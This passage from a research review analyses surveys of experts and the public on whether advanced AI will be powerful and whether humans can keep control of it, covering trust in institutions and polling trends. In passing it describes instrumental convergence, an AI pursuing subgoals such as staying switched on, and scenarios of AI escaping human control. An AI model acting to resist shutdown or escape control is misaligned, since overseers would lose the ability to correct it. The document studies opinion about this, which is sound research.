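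The signatories can't be compared directly with outsiders, because a petition records only the people who agree with it. Their view is still better evidence than outsiders' views of how people close to the technology connect capability and control. They blame the speed of progress, so their view allows that equally powerful AI could be controllable if it arrived more slowly.

Other evidence from 2026 is about researchers' alarm or their preferences. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing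 or stopping frontier development. Like Field's question about when to build AGI, the survey measures what researchers want. Both reports are a reason to treat the figures from 2023 and 2024 as predating the latest advances.

### Experts beside the German public

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, to rate the same 71 possible futures for AI that 1,100 Germans had rated. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen within ten years than the public did (+25 against +13, on a scale from −100 to +100) and less risky (+19 against +35).

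The averages cover scenarios ranging from self-driving cars to AI with a sense of humour, but the first finding reverses for the scenarios that matter most for control.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learns faster than humans | +42 | +61 | +9 | +35 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +25 | +30 | +10 | +43 |
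| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 | +16 | +49 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 | +50 | +53 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |

Experts and the public thought it about equally likely that AI would be more capable than humans, but experts thought it much less likely that humans would lose control of it. Experts were also much more likely than the public to expect AI to make independent decisions. They seem to distinguish between an AI that acts on its own and one that nobody can control, perhaps because they know of many systems, such as automated trading programs, that act on their own every day and can be switched off.

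But part of the gap must come from doubts about capability. Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to be more intelligent than humans, and anyone who doubts that has less reason to expect a loss of control.

Experts also separated capability from control in their risk ratings. They saw little risk in AI that surpasses humans in learning, ability or intelligence, but considerable risk in AI beyond human control. The public gave all four scenarios fairly high risk ratings, so it seems to distinguish less between powerful AI and uncontrollable AI.

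Each expert rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one, and differences of about 20 points could be chance. The 42-point gap on loss of control is unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain that expertise caused it. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own networks and published email addresses, and 11 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic. Nearly four-fifths of the experts were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. These differences in age and sex could have produced some of the gap.

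Experts who expected more of the scenarios to happen also saw more benefit in AI (correlation 0.40) and viewed it more favourably (0.39). Among the public, these correlations were only 0.14 and 0.04. High expectations are therefore associated with enthusiasm among these academics, but with alarm among Field's safety researchers.

Experts' views of risk and benefit were also less strongly correlated (−0.30) than the public's (−0.64). If the affect heuristic produces this correlation, it seems to influence experts less, which would help explain why they can find an AI impressive without finding it uncontrollable.

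### Did the arguments persuade them?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The survey asked how well people knew several ideas from that research, including scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs, compared with 41% of the rest.

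A second idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Experts who knew the idea tended to trust the off switch less, which makes sense because instrumental convergence is itself an argument that an off switch may not work. The correlation was −0.30, the strongest between familiarity and any of the beliefs. Familiarity with safety ideas was almost uncorrelated with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

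Only 20 to 25 people knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is three or four people. If that group included all seven safety researchers, none of whom trusted the off switch, then a little over 20% of the others trusted it. This is still lower than 41%, but it is based on fewer than 20 people.

The survey also included an experiment on persuasion. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse, served as the comparison. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no passage had a statistically significant effect.

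Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, so only a large effect could have shown up. Five minutes of reading is also much less exposure to a subject than years of study. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the arguments persuade people, but it provides no evidence that sceptics would change their minds if they heard them.

In a larger test of a related idea, AI Impacts asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Most researchers evidently don't need to have thought much about the subject to give a figure that high. But this test only covers how likely people think disaster is, so familiarity could still affect what they think about off switches.

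People who are already worried about AI also seek out arguments about its risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk. Before the event began, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among machine-learning authors who answered a similar question in 2023. The slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may account for some of the difference, but most of it probably reflects who chose to attend.

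The same kind of selection probably affects Field's safety researchers. Students who apply for AI safety fellowships have usually decided that AI might be dangerous before they learn what scalable oversight is. Reading may then turn their vague worry into a specific belief that the off switch won't work, while colleagues who weren't worried never come across the term "scalable oversight".

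## Does trust in companies and governments explain who expects control?

Most people cannot check whether anyone could switch off an advanced AI system. The experts in Field's survey could draw on years of work on AI, but most people have to rely on other clues, such as what they think of the people in charge. They may judge whether AI will stay under control from a company's broken promises or their government's good record in emergencies. Trust in institutions could therefore explain why two people who expect equally capable AI disagree about whether it can be controlled.

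Slovic argues more generally, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, that bitter public conflicts over technology come largely from distrust of the people who manage the risks. He rejects the idea that the public is ignorant or irrational.

### Trust in place of knowledge

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. Trust was strongly correlated with ratings of risk and benefit for hazards the students knew little about, but not significantly for familiar ones. If the same pattern holds for AI, trust in companies and governments should matter a great deal to people who have barely used AI, and less as they get to know it.

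A much larger repeat of the study contradicted it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, questioned 1,070 people, mostly students, about 33 hazards. People again saw less risk where they trusted the authorities more, but the link was slightly stronger for hazards they felt they knew well. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers vary) rated the risk about 0.18 standard deviations lower for hazards they felt they knew well and 0.15 lower for the others.

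These effects are modest. People who trusted the authorities more on average also gave lower average risk ratings, with a correlation of −0.22. Differences in trust accounted for only about 5% of the differences in how risky people found the hazards overall.

AI wasn't among the 33 hazards. The closest was social media, which people said they knew more about than any other hazard except smoking. Yet their confidence in the authorities regulating it averaged 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 7, lower than for everything except lobbying and climate change. People can evidently feel familiar with a digital technology without trusting those who oversee it.

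Pauer and colleagues also explored whether trust matters more to people who lack personal control over a hazard. It mattered slightly more, with an effect of −0.13 where people felt they had little control and −0.10 where they felt they had more. They suggest that people who can't manage a threat themselves depend on someone powerful to do it. AI seems to fit, since most US adults told Pew that they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. But Pauer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in detail beforehand, and such a small difference would explain very little about who expects control of AI.

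### Wanting to keep control and knowing how

Trusting an AI company could mean believing that it wants to keep AI safe, or that it knows how. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) uses "trust" for a judgment that someone shares one's values and "confidence" for an expectation based on performance. *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (Earle and Siegrist, 2008) adds that the relationship between trust and perceived risk depends on how morally important an issue seems to people and how much they know. The retired teacher, who thinks nobody will be able to switch AI off, might therefore ask what the companies care about, while the accountant might only ask whether the software has worked so far.

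Research on nuclear power seems to show that trust in the authorities' goodwill works differently from trust in their competence. Xiao, Liu and Feldman (2017), in *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, surveyed 491 people living or working near the Qinshan plant in China. Of these, 56.6% supported nuclear power as a way of generating electricity, but only 24.1% accepted a plant being built locally. People who trusted the authorities' goodwill saw less risk, and people who trusted their competence saw more benefit.

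The evidence for this separation is weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues first fitted a model in which each kind of trust could affect both risk and benefit, and none of the four effects was distinguishable from zero. The estimates for risk even pointed the other way, with trust in competence lowering it and trust in goodwill raising it, but their margins of error were very large. Margins that large usually occur when two measures overlap too much for a model to tell them apart. The separation appeared after the researchers removed two of the four effects, and removing the other two might have produced a different pattern.

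Trust in competence is also hard to separate from the expectation of control. Xiao and colleagues measured it by asking whether the plant's operators "can effectively control risks" there, which is a question about technical control. If a survey of AI did the same, people who trusted the companies' competence would almost by definition expect control, and the correlation would explain nothing. Trust in companies' intentions is a more interesting candidate explanation, because a company can sincerely want to keep control and fail.

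People may not separate intentions from competence when they judge institutions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,198 people read about decisions on tax, welfare and bail made by humans or with AI. They said whether they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests, and whether they could trust it to make quick and good decisions. The average answers were almost identical (3.01 and 3.02 out of 7). The published reliability figures imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the two answers, so people who trusted the government's intentions usually trusted its competence too.

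### How much trust there is

Few Americans trust either the companies or the government on AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 3% said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much, and 45% none at all.

In May, CBS News (2026) found that 32% of US adults thought government policy would ensure that AI was used appropriately, while 67% thought it wouldn't. Doubt was much more common among Democrats (80%) than among Republicans (47%), though the partisan gap has not always run in this direction. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters reported by The Washington Times (2026), 20% preferred the Republicans on AI and 19% the Democrats. A third called both inadequate, and 24% saw little difference between them.

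These figures concern leaders, policies and parties, so the small differences between them don't show which institution people trust least. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because the surveys it analysed used the same scale for each question about trust. The surveys, from November 2024, covered 1,040 people in the UK and 2,195 in Japan.

| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | UK | Japan |
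|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 4.76 | 4.19 |
| People in general | 3.52 | 3.12 |
| The national government | 2.85 | 3.36 |
| AI | 2.48 | 3.41 |

In both countries people trusted university scientists far more than they trusted their government. An American who distrusts AI companies and Congress might therefore still expect AI to be controlled if she thinks scientists are making sure of it. Polls that measure trust only in companies and politicians would miss this reason.

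*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of the Sentience Institute's survey data, concludes that Americans' trust in government, trust in the AI industry and trust in AI itself are meaningfully distinct, although all of them can matter for attitudes to regulation. So a finding about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

### Distrust without loss of control

Trust in AI companies does not seem necessary for expecting control. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% of adults agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, but in another survey only 24% trusted AI companies' leaders. If both figures are right, at least 17% of Americans believe that current systems obey humans but don't trust the people who run the companies. This minimum is rough because the surveys were 11 months apart.

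People can consistently distrust AI companies and expect powerful AI to be controllable. In the May CBS poll, 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. A company can hardly gain power from a machine that doesn't follow its instructions, so anyone who thinks the companies will succeed is assuming that they can control their systems. These people would worry about powerful AI because of who benefits from that control.

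Many people hold a mixed view of the companies. In the same poll, 71% thought that companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed companies had both motives. A single rating of trust can't show this, because two people could each give a company 3 out of 7 for different reasons. One might expect it to cure diseases and grab power, while the other expects it to lose control of its products.

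Trust should therefore predict some controllability beliefs better than others. People who distrust companies' motives have good reason to doubt that society can direct AI, but much less reason to doubt that engineers can switch it off, unless they also think the companies will skimp on safety. This is probably the nurse's position.

### What trust might be doing

If a survey did find that people who trust AI companies are more likely to expect control, trust might be causing that expectation, as the theories above suggest, or a good or bad feeling about AI might be shaping both answers. Trust might also affect expectations of control only among people who expect AI to be powerful, because others see little to control.

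Here is an invented example of this last possibility. Each percentage is the share of a group that expects humans to keep control.

| | Trust the people in charge | Don't trust them |
|---|---|---|
| **Expect powerful AI** | 70% | 20% |
| **Expect limited AI** | 80% | 75% |

A researcher could describe such data with the equation

C = a + bT + cP + dTP

where C is the percentage expecting control, T is 1 for people who trust those in charge and 0 for others, and P is 1 for people who expect powerful AI and 0 for others. In the table a is 75, b is 5, c is −55 and d is 45. Trust adds 5 points among people who expect limited AI and 50 points among those who expect powerful AI. If half of each trust group expected powerful AI, a survey that ignored capability would find an overall gap of 27.5 points, which describes neither group.

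If trust alone produced belief in control, b would be large and d close to zero. If a general feeling about AI were responsible, b and d would both shrink towards zero after the researcher controlled for that feeling. Researchers would also need experiments to separate the effect of trust from the effect of feeling. They could tell a random half of respondents that inspectors had caught an AI company hiding a safety failure, and see whether this made them less likely to expect control. They could tell others something pleasant about AI but unrelated to anyone's honesty, such as that it had deciphered a lost poem. If that made people trust the companies more, their feeling about AI would be affecting their trust.

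Nobody seems to have published these tests for beliefs about whether AI can be controlled. Existing studies mostly measure trust in AI or support for it, which are related to those beliefs but more easily influenced by a good mood.

### How much is general feeling?

Pickering and colleagues came closest to checking this for AI. They found that in both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists and other people more also trusted AI more. They then controlled for fear of AI, optimism about it, and people's confidence that they knew how it could help them.

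In the UK, allowing for general feelings about AI reduced the link between trust in government and trust in AI from 0.163 to 0.102, and the link between trust in scientists and trust in AI from 0.143 to 0.097, a drop of about a third in each case. In Japan the reductions were much smaller, from 0.149 to 0.140 for government and from 0.294 to 0.252 for scientists. General feelings about AI therefore seem to explain some of the connection in the UK and little of it in Japan, and trust in institutions is still linked to trust in AI after allowing for them.

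The remaining links are small in Britain. A Briton who rated their trust in the government 7 out of 7 would typically trust AI about 0.6 points more than a similar Briton who rated it 1. The same difference in optimism would add about 2.2 points. People's habits in using rating scales, like those in the German telephone survey, may also explain part of the link. A person can also trust AI because it is accurate without having a view on whether humans could stop it.

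Trust also predicts Americans' opinions about AI. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* found that trust predicted the opinions of 981 US adults better than knowledge, media use or ways of coping with threats from AI did. *In AI We Trust* (2025), a national survey, found that respondents with more trust in the people and organisations that are supposed to manage AI responsibly were also more supportive of AI. Their perceptions of risk and benefit accounted for only part of this link.

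The link between trust and support differed significantly in strength or direction between liberals and conservatives, as did the link between media habits and trust. This makes it hard to assume that more trust would make everyone more relaxed about AI. Conservatives and liberals may trust different people to manage AI, and they may want different things from it.

Research on gene technology gives a stronger reason for caution about cause and effect. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, analysed surveys from 1994 to 2002 in which 8,730 Australians rated eight uses of genetic modification, from cancer treatments to fresher tomatoes. People who liked one use tended to like the rest (an average correlation of 0.51). Support depended mainly on whether people approved of the technology's purpose. Trust in scientists increased support, and anxiety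 about risks reduced it.

But the effects also ran in the opposite direction. Kelley treats a correlation between what people want and what they believe to be true as a sign of this. Scientists' ability to judge the safety of a tomato doesn't depend on whether a shopper wants better tomatoes, so if shoppers who want them also trust the scientists more, the wish is probably influencing the trust. Kelley allowed for influence in both directions and found feedback large enough to make ordinary regressions misleading. His estimates still depend on assumptions about which attitudes can affect which, and surveys can't fully test those assumptions.

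CBS News appears to have found the same pattern for AI. People who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI were especially likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. They may expect job losses because they expect weak policy, which would be sensible, but it is equally possible that people who dislike AI expect the worst from both the government and the job market.

Siegrist's later review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), concludes that the importance of trust varies between hazards and groups of people, and that most studies are surveys, which provide limited information about causality. The evidence is therefore strongest for a link between trust and attitudes to technology. It also gives good reason to think that general feeling contributes, but it doesn't show whether raising someone's trust would change their mind about an off switch.

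### Does capable AI seem more trustworthy?

If expecting powerful AI made people distrust the companies and governments in charge of it, it could indirectly lead them to expect a loss of control. Two surveys offer some evidence on whether seeing AI as more capable raises or lowers trust, but both are about trust in the technology, not in companies or governments.

Pickering and colleagues asked workers whether AI would replace their job role entirely, which is a narrow expectation about AI's capability because it concerns a single job. In Japan, workers who agreed more strongly tended to trust AI slightly more, even after controlling for optimism, fear and the other measures. The difference in trust between the lowest and highest levels of agreement was about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. In the UK there was no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that Japan's ageing population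 and labour shortages may make automation look necessary, so workers there could welcome a forecast that might be bad news in the UK.

In China, people who thought automated systems were competent did not find AI less risky. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, used interviews with a national sample between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked whether automated systems are competent, are benevolent and have integrity, and how willing people generally are to trust them. They estimated how each belief was related to perceived benefits and risks, controlling for the others and for knowledge of AI.

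| Belief about automated systems | Link with perceived benefits | Link with perceived risks |
|---|---|---|
| They are competent | +0.13 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| They have integrity | +0.16 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| They are benevolent | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| General willingness to trust them | +0.02 | +0.07 |

People who saw the systems as competent tended to expect more from AI and to be readier to accept it. Worry was clearly lower only among people who saw the systems as well-intentioned. Ding and colleagues suggest that competence can make large-scale consequences and loss of human control easier to imagine. In one of their checks, which covered particular products, people who rated the systems as more competent saw more risk.

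The results can't show whether this happened with control, because the risk questions covered matters such as jobs, privacy and bias. The main analysis also left out 3,677 of the 10,294 people with valid answers because they answered "don't know" to key questions. They were probably the people least familiar with AI, for whom Siegrist and Cvetkovich would expect trust to matter most.

Seeing AI as able to act alone may affect trust differently from seeing it as competent. *Suspicious of AI?* reports a link between seeing AI as autonomous and believing conspiracy theories about it. Such theories usually involve distrust of whoever is behind the technology, so the link suggests that perceived autonomy and distrust are related. A chess program is extremely competent but has no independence, so admiring its skill gives nobody a reason to suspect its makers. An agent that spends money or sends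 emails on its own can give people a reason, even if it does both badly. Surveys that ask how "advanced" AI will become don't specify which quality they mean, and people's answers about trust may depend on which one they have in mind.

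## How have these beliefs changed, and has the link between them changed?

Americans rate AI's abilities more highly than they did a few years ago, and they have become more worried about its effects since 2024. Republicans used to be less confident in AI than Democrats but are now more confident. Nobody seems to have asked the same people about both AI's power and its controllability at two different times, so we don't know whether the link between those beliefs has changed. Nearly all the repeated polls are American and track one belief at a time.

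### Two ways for opinion to change

A belief can become more common without any change in which other beliefs go with it, and vice versa. Suppose a pollster questions 100 people in 2020 and another 100 in 2026. The table gives one invented result for 2020 and two possible results for 2026.

| Invented survey | Expect powerful AI | Expect loss of control | Expect both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
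| 2020 | 30 | 30 | 16 | +0.33 |
| 2026, if both beliefs spread | 70 | 70 | 56 | +0.33 |
| 2026, if only the link changed | 30 | 30 | 2 | −0.33 |

If both beliefs spread, the number of people who hold both can more than triple while the link between them stays the same. In 2020, 53% of those who expected powerful AI also expected loss of control, compared with 20% of everyone else. In 2026 the figures are 80% and 47%, so the gap is still 33 points. People who read only about the tripling could wrongly conclude that the two beliefs had become more closely connected.

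In 2020, people who expected powerful AI were much more likely than others to expect loss of control. In 2026 they are much less likely to expect it (7%, compared with 40% of others). If only this link changed, a poll report that gave just the overall share of people holding each belief would show no change.

### What people think AI can do

Expectations of powerful AI were already high four years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans to forecast high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

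Zhang and Dafoe also combined the forecasts of the Americans they surveyed in 2018 into a single curve, which gave an even chance that AI would outdo the typical worker at almost everything by 2026. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious than the rest, giving an average chance of 48% by 2028 compared with 55%. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the even chance at 2061, although their definition was stricter.

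People's expectations of when AI will reach human-level intelligence may not have changed much. In two successive yearly polls by the research firm Public First, 56% and then 55% of Americans expected it by the end of the 2030s.

Opinions of what AI can do today have changed more. According to YouGov, about twice as many Americans consider computers smarter than humans as did in 2022, but the share is still small. In its February 2026 survey, 19% said that some technology was already more intelligent than people, 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually and 23% thought it unlikely.

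Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 to compare AI with people on particular tasks. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of that shift was to "about the same". The share who thought AI did better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task on the list.

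Small differences in wording can look like large changes in opinion. YouGov asked Americans twice in the summer of 2026 how well AI thinks.

| YouGov poll | AI is better | About the same | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 1 June, compared with humans | 17% | 21% | 43% |
| 16 to 20 July, compared with the average person | 33% | 25% | 29% |

The share who thought AI better than people nearly doubled in seven weeks, which is unlikely to reflect a real change of mind. The change in wording from "humans" to "the average person" may explain the rise, since "humans" may bring great scientists to mind and so set a higher bar. YouGov also asked its July respondents to compare AI with toddlers, college professors and Donald Trump, which may have influenced their answers. Opinion also varied by skill, with 44% thinking AI better than people at factual questions but only 25% at creative ones.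 If YouGov had used the two wordings a year apart, the difference would have looked like a dramatic trend.

Few polls keep the same wording for years, as Our World in Data noted in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). One exception is YouGov's tracker *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future*. Twice a year since January 2021, YouGov has asked about 1,000 Americans whether robots are already more intelligent than humans, will be able to become so, or never will. The tracker provides a consistent record of beliefs about capability, but it has no matching question about control.

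### Worry fell before it rose

Worry about AI was high in 2023, fell by early 2025 and then rose again.

| | 2023 | Low point | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April) | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |

Polls show that concern has grown since 2025 but has barely changed since 2023. YouGov (2023) conducted the April 2023 poll of 20,810 adults just after the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In another 2023 survey, the Sentience Institute asked almost the same question and found 52% concerned, so a six-point gap between two organisations' polls may not reflect a real difference in opinion.

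Quinnipiac's series starts in April 2025, close to the low point, so it mostly shows the rise. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% then to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Part of that increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share who didn't know fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who chose a side, the share choosing harm rose by less, from 54% to 62%.

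Trust in the people developing AI changed in the same way. The share of Americans who thought AI development was led by people or organisations that did not represent their interests rose from 37% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. The share who felt represented stayed at 5%, and the share who didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%, so some people who had no view of AI's leaders seem to have formed a negative one.

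In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned about threats to human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Quinnipiac had not asked either question before, so these results can't show whether concern or distrust had grown.

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still slightly above 2023 and 2024. Among adults aged 18 to 29, that share fell from 30% to 20% over the same period, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

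Trust in AI's answers has been steadier. The share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% in March 2025 to 50% in June (YouGov, 2025). By spring 2026 it was 45%, and distrust of AI to make ethical decisions had gone from 67% to 64%, according to YouGov. Changes of that size are close to what chance can produce in samples of about 1,100. Worry about AI's effects grew while trust in its output hardly changed, which is a reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

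### The question about control

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021, comes closest to tracking beliefs about both the power and controllability of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared answers from 2021 with those of 1,169 US adults in April and May 2023. Only nine of 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change after correction for multiple comparisons.

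In 2023, Americans felt more threatened by AI than before and were more inclined to think that existing AI could think analytically. These increases don't show whether the people who became more impressed by AI also became more afraid of it.

AIMS also asked when AI would become sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pain. The median forecast fell from ten years to five, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Sentience also differs from capability, since a system could run a power grid without feeling anything.

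In the Sentience Institute's 2023 surveys, only 27% of US adults trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of its current and future versions, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits. The first question is close to one about technical control, but it is about trust in particular people, and a respondent could think that somebody else would keep control if the creators failed. The data is also more than three years old and predates most of today's AI agents.

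The Sentience Institute ran AIMS again in 2025, with a supplement. If the supplement repeated the control question, the two results would provide the first real trend data on whether people think AI can be controlled. Until someone reports that comparison, the 27% figure is only a baseline. The Wisconsin finding that 41.5% think generative AI can only do what humans tell it to can't be used for comparison because the question was worded too differently.

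### Flat totals, changed patterns

The clearest change is in how confidence in AI differs by political party. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while overall confidence stayed at 46%. Rutgers University reported these results from two online surveys of about 5,000 adults each.

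The total stayed flat at 46% because confidence fell by 12 percentage points among Democrats and rose by 11 among Republicans. Both times, the total was close to the lower of the two parties' figures, so people who supported neither party must have been less confident than partisans.

This reversal is large when comparing the parties, but a person's party was a weak predictor of their confidence in AI in both 2024 and 2026. If the parties are the same size, the correlation between being a Democrat and being confident went from about +0.11 to about −0.12.

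The change of president in January 2025 is a likely cause. In early 2026, 50% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats told YouGov they trusted the US government at least somewhat to use technology responsibly. People who approve of the government may extend that approval to a technology it promotes. The Rutgers surveys can't test this explanation, because other things happened between them.

The Rutgers result shows how quickly a pattern can reverse while the total stays the same. It concerns people's confidence that AI will act in the public interest, not how capable they expect AI to be or whether they think it can be switched off. But the link between expecting powerful AI and expecting loss of control could have reversed too, and none of the published totals would show it.

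Fear of AI ending humanity has also become political, in this case because only liberals became more worried. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

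Clearer Thinking, by contrast, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Its measure combined 16 worries, including some that liberals and conservatives share, so averaging them could easily have hidden a political gap on one or two.

Similarly, Gallup's figures for harm were almost the same in 2023 and 2026, but young adults went from being less negative about AI than other people to more negative.

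| AI does more harm than good | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 39% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 47% |
| Aged 30 and over (estimated) | about 42% | about 37% |

The last row is based on the assumption that a fifth of adults are under 30. Older Americans seem to have become somewhat less negative about AI over the three years, while the youngest seem to have turned sharply against it.

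### Do the people most impressed by AI worry least?

By mid-2026 Republicans rated AI's abilities slightly higher than other Americans did. YouGov reported that 42% of Republicans in the May and June poll thought AI's reasoning was as good as humans' or better, compared with 38% of all adults. In July they were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above most of the people on YouGov's list. Conservatives were also less likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, so the political group that rated AI higher was now less worried about it.

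That pattern can hardly have existed in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally worried. It may be the best available hint, though a weak one, that the link between how powerful people think AI is and how much they fear it has changed, at least across political groups. The ability questions are about today's AI, not superintelligence. Republicans are also more likely to use AI, and people who use it a lot tend to think more highly of it. The biggest weakness is that the figures are group averages. Within each party, the people most impressed by AI might still be the most afraid of it, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cho's ratings of the reactor and the bicycle.

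The link between using AI and worrying about it also appears to have reversed. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By the summer of 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States, compared with 54% of non-users, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

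The surveys don't establish that heavy users went from being the most worried people to the least, because the questions differed. A heavy user can expect AI to help the economy and still think there is some chance that it will kill everyone. The users have also changed. In April 2023 they were early adopters, whereas by 2026 nearly three-quarters of adults had tried a major AI tool.

### Asking the same people again

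Most of these polls use a new sample each time, so they can show that a total has changed but not who changed their mind. Annenberg's survey is an exception, since 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in its June and July 2026 round had also taken part in February and March.

The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%. Individual answers changed more. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, so winter answers accounted for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in summer answers. Some of the rest must be real changes of mind that cancelled out, and some must be carelessness or a different mood on the day. Two interviews are too few to tell these apart.

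Overall, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The rise was about the same when Annenberg counted only people who had answered twice, so it reflects people becoming more opposed rather than differences between the samples.

Annenberg did not ask people in either wave how capable AI will become or whether humans can control it. If it had, researchers could have checked whether people who came to expect more powerful AI between the two interviews also became more likely to expect loss of control. Another study may have done this, but none seems to be well known.

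The trends can still limit how strong the link could be, but ordinary polls would probably miss a weak link. In the German telephone survey, the correlation between expecting human-like AI output and fearing uncontrollable AI was about +0.17. If the same figure held for Americans, and expecting powerful AI caused the extra fear, a 20-point rise in the share expecting powerful AI would raise the share fearing loss of control by only about 3 points (0.17 × 20). A single YouGov poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6.

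Among liberals, worry about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points. If the link were as strong as it was in Germany in 2023, the share of liberals expecting powerful AI would have had to grow by more than 100 points to explain this rise, which is impossible. Either the link is now far stronger, or most of the new worry came from something other than higher expectations of AI, such as distrust of the government or news about AI agents.

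A statement in YouGov's May and June poll offers another way to track the link between these beliefs. It was a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who campaigns against building superintelligence, that if anybody builds one, everyone on Earth will die. Without seeing his name, 22% of Americans agreed and 50% disagreed. Because the claim is conditional, people who doubt that AI will ever be so powerful can still answer it. Asking it every year would show whether people were becoming more or less afraid of what very powerful AI would do, separately from whether they expected anyone to build it. It would miss people who expect humans to lose control of AI but survive.

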